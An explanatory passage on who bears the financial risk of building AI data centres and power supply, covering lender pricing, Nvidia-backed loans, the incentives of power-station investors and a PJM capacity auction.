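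Risk-sharing therefore leads to overbuilding mainly when the people who bear the risk don't charge for it. Chip lenders do charge for it, as the gap between CoreWeave's 7% and 11% loans shows, and they can decline to lend. The Indonesian company ZanKore missed its October target for spreading a $3.1 billion loan among lenders, even though Nvidia planned to support the project. Nvidia gains from such support through chip sales, so it has a reason to accept projects that an independent guarantor would reject. Electricity customers may benefit if a large data centre helps pay for the grid, but they can't refuse the risk or charge for it.

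The case for sharing risk is that many useful projects are too large for one company to bear alone. Nvidia argues that AI developers have strong demand but lack the long credit history needed for a 20-year lease. If lenders turned them all away, only the richest technology companies could build at this scale. Spreading the risk can also bring in investors who could survive a loss that would bankrupt the developer.

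Crosier and colleagues model how fast an investor adds power stations when demand, construction times and future electricity prices are uncertain. Each new station lowers the price that the investor's existing stations earn, so the investor may stop building even while demand is growing. PJM's July 2026 auction is consistent with this. It attracted only about 0.5 gigawatts of new capacity for 2028–29, although forecast demand for that year rose by about 2 gigawatts.

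This is better evidence for sharing the risk of power supply than of data centres, because the model covers power stations in Texas and AI companies have shown little reluctance to build. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* recommends that regulators separate reusable infrastructure from assets that depend on one developer or one optimistic forecast. Other customers might reasonably share the risk of a power line that a factory could use in 2050, but they have much less reason to share the risk of a hall full of chips that will be obsolete by 2032.
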